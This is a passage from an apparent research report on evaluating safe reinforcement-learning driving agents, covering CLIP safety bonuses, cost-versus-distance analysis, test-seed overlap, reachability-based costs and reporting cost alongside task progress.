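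The bonus may have encouraged some cars to stay put. In videos from Hard, the median value of the gate was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the bonus was close to a constant 0.06 points per step. A car parked for a whole episode would collect about 60 points, whereas arriving earns 10 and ends the bonus. If an agent's expected loss in traffic is hundreds of points, training might well favor waiting. Training with a constant bonus would test this explanation. It does not account for what happened on Easy.

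Agents in other suites also reach a low cost without doing the task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that two methods had almost the same cost, 57.2 and 55.8, in Safety-Gymnasium's Push task with the Car robot, but the second had a reward of −9.05 and had effectively failed. In the Button task, the second method cut cost by 88% but had a reward of −14.12.

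### Cost and distance in FormulaOne

On FormulaOne's hardest level, no agent completed a single stage in any of the 1,000 test episodes. The table shows the average cost and the distance driven, in the simulator's own units, for six methods. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Method | Cost | Distance | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 342.0 | 5.69 | 60 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.8 | 3.47 | 25 |
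| CPO | 38.9 | 2.23 | 17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP bonus and multiplier term, no gate | 22.6 | 2.14 | 11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP bonus only | 21.6 | 1.91 | 11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with bonus, multiplier term and gate | 15.7 | 2.31 | 7 |

Cost and distance have a correlation of 0.98 across these six averages. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost on this track largely reflects less movement. But the correlation depends heavily on the top two rows. The other four methods drove nearly the same distance, yet their costs differ by a factor of 2.5. Across 950 individual episodes, the correlation is only 0.38.

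If distance alone explained the differences in cost, the last column would be roughly constant, but it falls from 60 to 7. This does not prove the slower cars drove more carefully. A car that stays near its starting point may not have reached many barriers, and one wedged against a wall adds cost without adding distance. Because no car reached even its first goal, neither column can show which method is safer.

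Two other details of the experiment could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. The return logged during training was about 64 for several CLIP agents and less than 1 for PPO-Lagrangian, but nearly all of the 64 points came from the CLIP bonus. Without it, every method's return was close to zero. Also, one run had saved only its untrained starting policy, which had a mean cost of 308, compared with 27 and 16 for the other two runs of the same method. Including it would have raised that method's average from 22 to 117.

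The choice of baseline mattered just as much. Tetteh and Fleming had two versions of PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP, which differed in the number of updates per batch, the starting value of the multiplier and the seeds. In one set of tests, their mean costs were 10.7 and 108.6. The agents with CLIP and the gate had a mean cost of 22.1, about twice that of the first baseline and a fifth that of the second. The first baseline had the more closely matched settings, but only two runs.

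### Why the scores gave no warning

Tetteh and Fleming looked for advance warning of collisions in 360 FormulaOne episodes driven by two kinds of policy. For each step without contact, they checked whether a collision followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps are 1.6 seconds of simulated driving).

They used AUC to measure whether the scores gave warning of a collision. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen frame from shortly before a collision has a higher score than a randomly chosen frame with no collision soon after. A score unrelated to collisions gives 0.5, and one that is always higher before a collision gives 1. The 96 values they calculated for the safe score, the danger score, the gate, and the difference between the two scores were all between 0.15 and 0.50. The number of steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better, with values between 0.51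 and 0.61.

A value below 0.5 can still be useful, because a score that reliably falls before a collision is also a warning. The safe score should fall before a collision, but the danger score fell too, by a similar amount. Pictures taken close to a barrier apparently match every caption less well, whether it describes safety or danger. Tetteh and Fleming also tested the gate in reverse, treating a low value as the warning. At the two longest horizons, they found a value of at most 0.58, below the 0.60 they had required as evidence of a warning.

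The danger score also hardly varied, so a learning algorithm could learn little from it. Over almost 180,000 steps, its mean was 0.626 and its standard deviation was 0.0065, about 1% of the mean.

These results apply to CLIP in FormulaOne. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure advance warning in MetaDrive, where CLIP scored a view from above. CLIP dates from 2021, and a newer image-text model might detect an approaching collision better. Tetteh and Fleming tried replacing CLIP with the larger Qwen2-VL-7B, but three runs showed no clear difference in cost. Each scoring call also took more than 100 milliseconds, while a FormulaOne step lasts 40 milliseconds.

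### Test scenes and traffic

The MetaDrive tests had the seed problem described in *Seeing Before Colliding*. With seeds 10,000 to 10,049 and a pool of 10,000 scenarios, the cars drove scenarios 0 to 49 of the training pool. ALF's code for loading MetaDrive handles seeds the same way, so with its default pool of 5,000, the same seeds would also select the first 50 scenarios.

Tetteh and Fleming did not record which scenarios the agents trained on, so the overlap with the 50 test scenarios is unknown, though it may be small. A million training steps contain at least 1,000 episodes. If each episode draws a scenario at random from 10,000, an agent would have trained on about 5 of the test scenarios after 1,000 episodes, or about 20 after 5,000 shorter ones. Even if the overlap is small, the results cover only scenarios like those in training.

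Tetteh and Fleming made the final tests repeatable by fixing the traffic and opening a new simulator for every episode. When they ran five episodes twice this way, each episode had the same return, cost and length both times.

An earlier round of tests used random traffic, one shared simulator, a pool of 100 scenarios and 20 episodes per run. It would have led to quite different conclusions.

| Setting | Earlier tests: without CLIP, with CLIP | Final tests: without CLIP, with CLIP |
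|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30.0%, 35.0% | 14.0%, 32.7% |
| Medium | 41.0%, 26.0% | 26.0%, 28.0% |
| Hard | 28.3%, 26.7% | 31.6%, 19.4% |

The improvement was on Medium in the earlier tests and on Hard in the final ones. The two rounds also tested different trained policies, so the test procedure may not fully explain the difference. But someone who saw only the earlier figures would have concluded that CLIP helps in medium traffic.

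Using separate seed ranges for training and testing would avoid the overlap. According to MetaDrive's documentation, each process can hold only one copy of the simulator, so the training and testing environments need separate processes, or the program must close one before opening the other. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, the seeds do not control the starting positions, so Tetteh and Fleming could only run more episodes, 200 per policy.

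### A cost that rises before the collision

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, changed the cost itself. Their cost depends on whether the car can still stay safe, which can be determined by reachability analysis. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, similar to packed snow, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 38 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 20 metres ahead, the car has to steer around it, but steering may not help if the car is already sliding.

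They first define a number h that is negative when the car is safe and positive when it is not. It combines the gap between the car and the obstacle, both treated as rectangles, with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability. The larger of the two dangers dominates. They then define V as the worst value of h that lies ahead if the car is driven as well as possible despite disturbances, and turn V into a cost:

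$$V(x)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{0\le s\le N} h(x_s),\qquad c(x)=\min\!\Big(1,\ \max\big(0,\ V(x)/\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

Here x is the current state, N is the number of steps considered and ε sets how quickly the cost grows.

Suppose a recorded car slides into an obstacle, and h is −0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 on three successive steps. If no action could have prevented the collision, V is 0.2 on all three steps. With ε = 0.4, the cost is 0.5 on each of them, although the car touches the obstacle only on the last. If a better driver could have swerved at the first step and kept h below −0.1, V is at most −0.1 at that step and the cost is zero. The agent therefore incurs no cost for being near an obstacle it can still avoid.

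Computing V exactly is impractical for a realistic model of a car, so Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V from recorded driving. They then trained a steering policy in simulation, using SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier. One comparison method differed only in using h instead of V, so its cost stayed at zero until the car hit the obstacle or became unstable. Another used V with an ordinary multiplier update. The table shows the results over ten seeds.

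| Cost and multiplier | No collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| V, PID multiplier | 100% | 100% |
| h, PID multiplier | 100% | 70% |
| V, ordinary multiplier | 100% | 90% |

No method hit the obstacle, so a collision count alone would show no difference between the methods. Reaching the goal also required the car to return to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far. The agent with the forward-looking cost did better on this stricter test, and it did not avoid collisions by staying still. But if each seed contributed one test run, the gap between 100% and 70% is three runs. If the two methods were equally good, all three failures would fall on the other method by chance about one time in ten.

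Jiang and colleagues also installed the policy in a production car and drove it at an obstacle at about 15 metres per second on a slippery test surface, with electronic stability control switched off. Compared with a conventional planner and controller, the policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 metres per second and the largest steering angle from 11.25 to 4.96 degrees. This shows that a policy trained in simulation with such a cost can work on a real car. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of the cost, because the conventional system did not use reinforcement learning.

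This required people to do a lot of dangerous driving. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs, which became about 4.4 million data points after the researchers added mirrored and shifted copies. About 35% of the trajectories in the data counted as collisions. The study covers one stationary obstacle on a straight road, with a separate controller holding the speed. The researchers left moving obstacles and traffic for future work, while MetaDrive has dozens of both on a single map.

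Recordings are much cheaper to make in a simulator. Keswani and colleagues compared their method with FISOR, an earlier method that also learns reachability from recordings, on MetaDrive tasks with a cost limit of 5. They scored both methods by average episode cost, which does not measure how early either method detects danger.

### Reporting cost with progress

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests robots that find and fetch objects, reports cost, task success and episode length. A lower cost can mean a safer path, or an episode that ended before the robot reached its goal. These three measures would also distinguish most cases in MetaDrive. A car that stays parked has a low cost, no success and a full-length episode, while a careful driver has a low cost and arrives.

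Adding safety and success into one score can again hide that a robot is inactive. Tomilin and colleagues count a win only for the method with the highest reward among those within the cost limit, so an inactive robot would rarely win. But they also publish a total that adds a method's wins to the share of environments in which it was safe, and an inactive robot could still do well on the safety share.

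For driving, the share of episodes in which the car arrives without any contact would also reveal inactivity, because a parked car scores zero. This share should be reported alongside the cost, because the share alone does not distinguish a brief touch from a long scrape.

MetaDrive's documented code already stores the points for progress and speed in the step information, under the name "step_reward", before it replaces the reward with a crash penalty. Adding these points up over an episode measures driving separately from crash penalties. On Hard, this total would show directly whether the agents with CLIP had learned to drive around hazards or had mostly stayed away from them.
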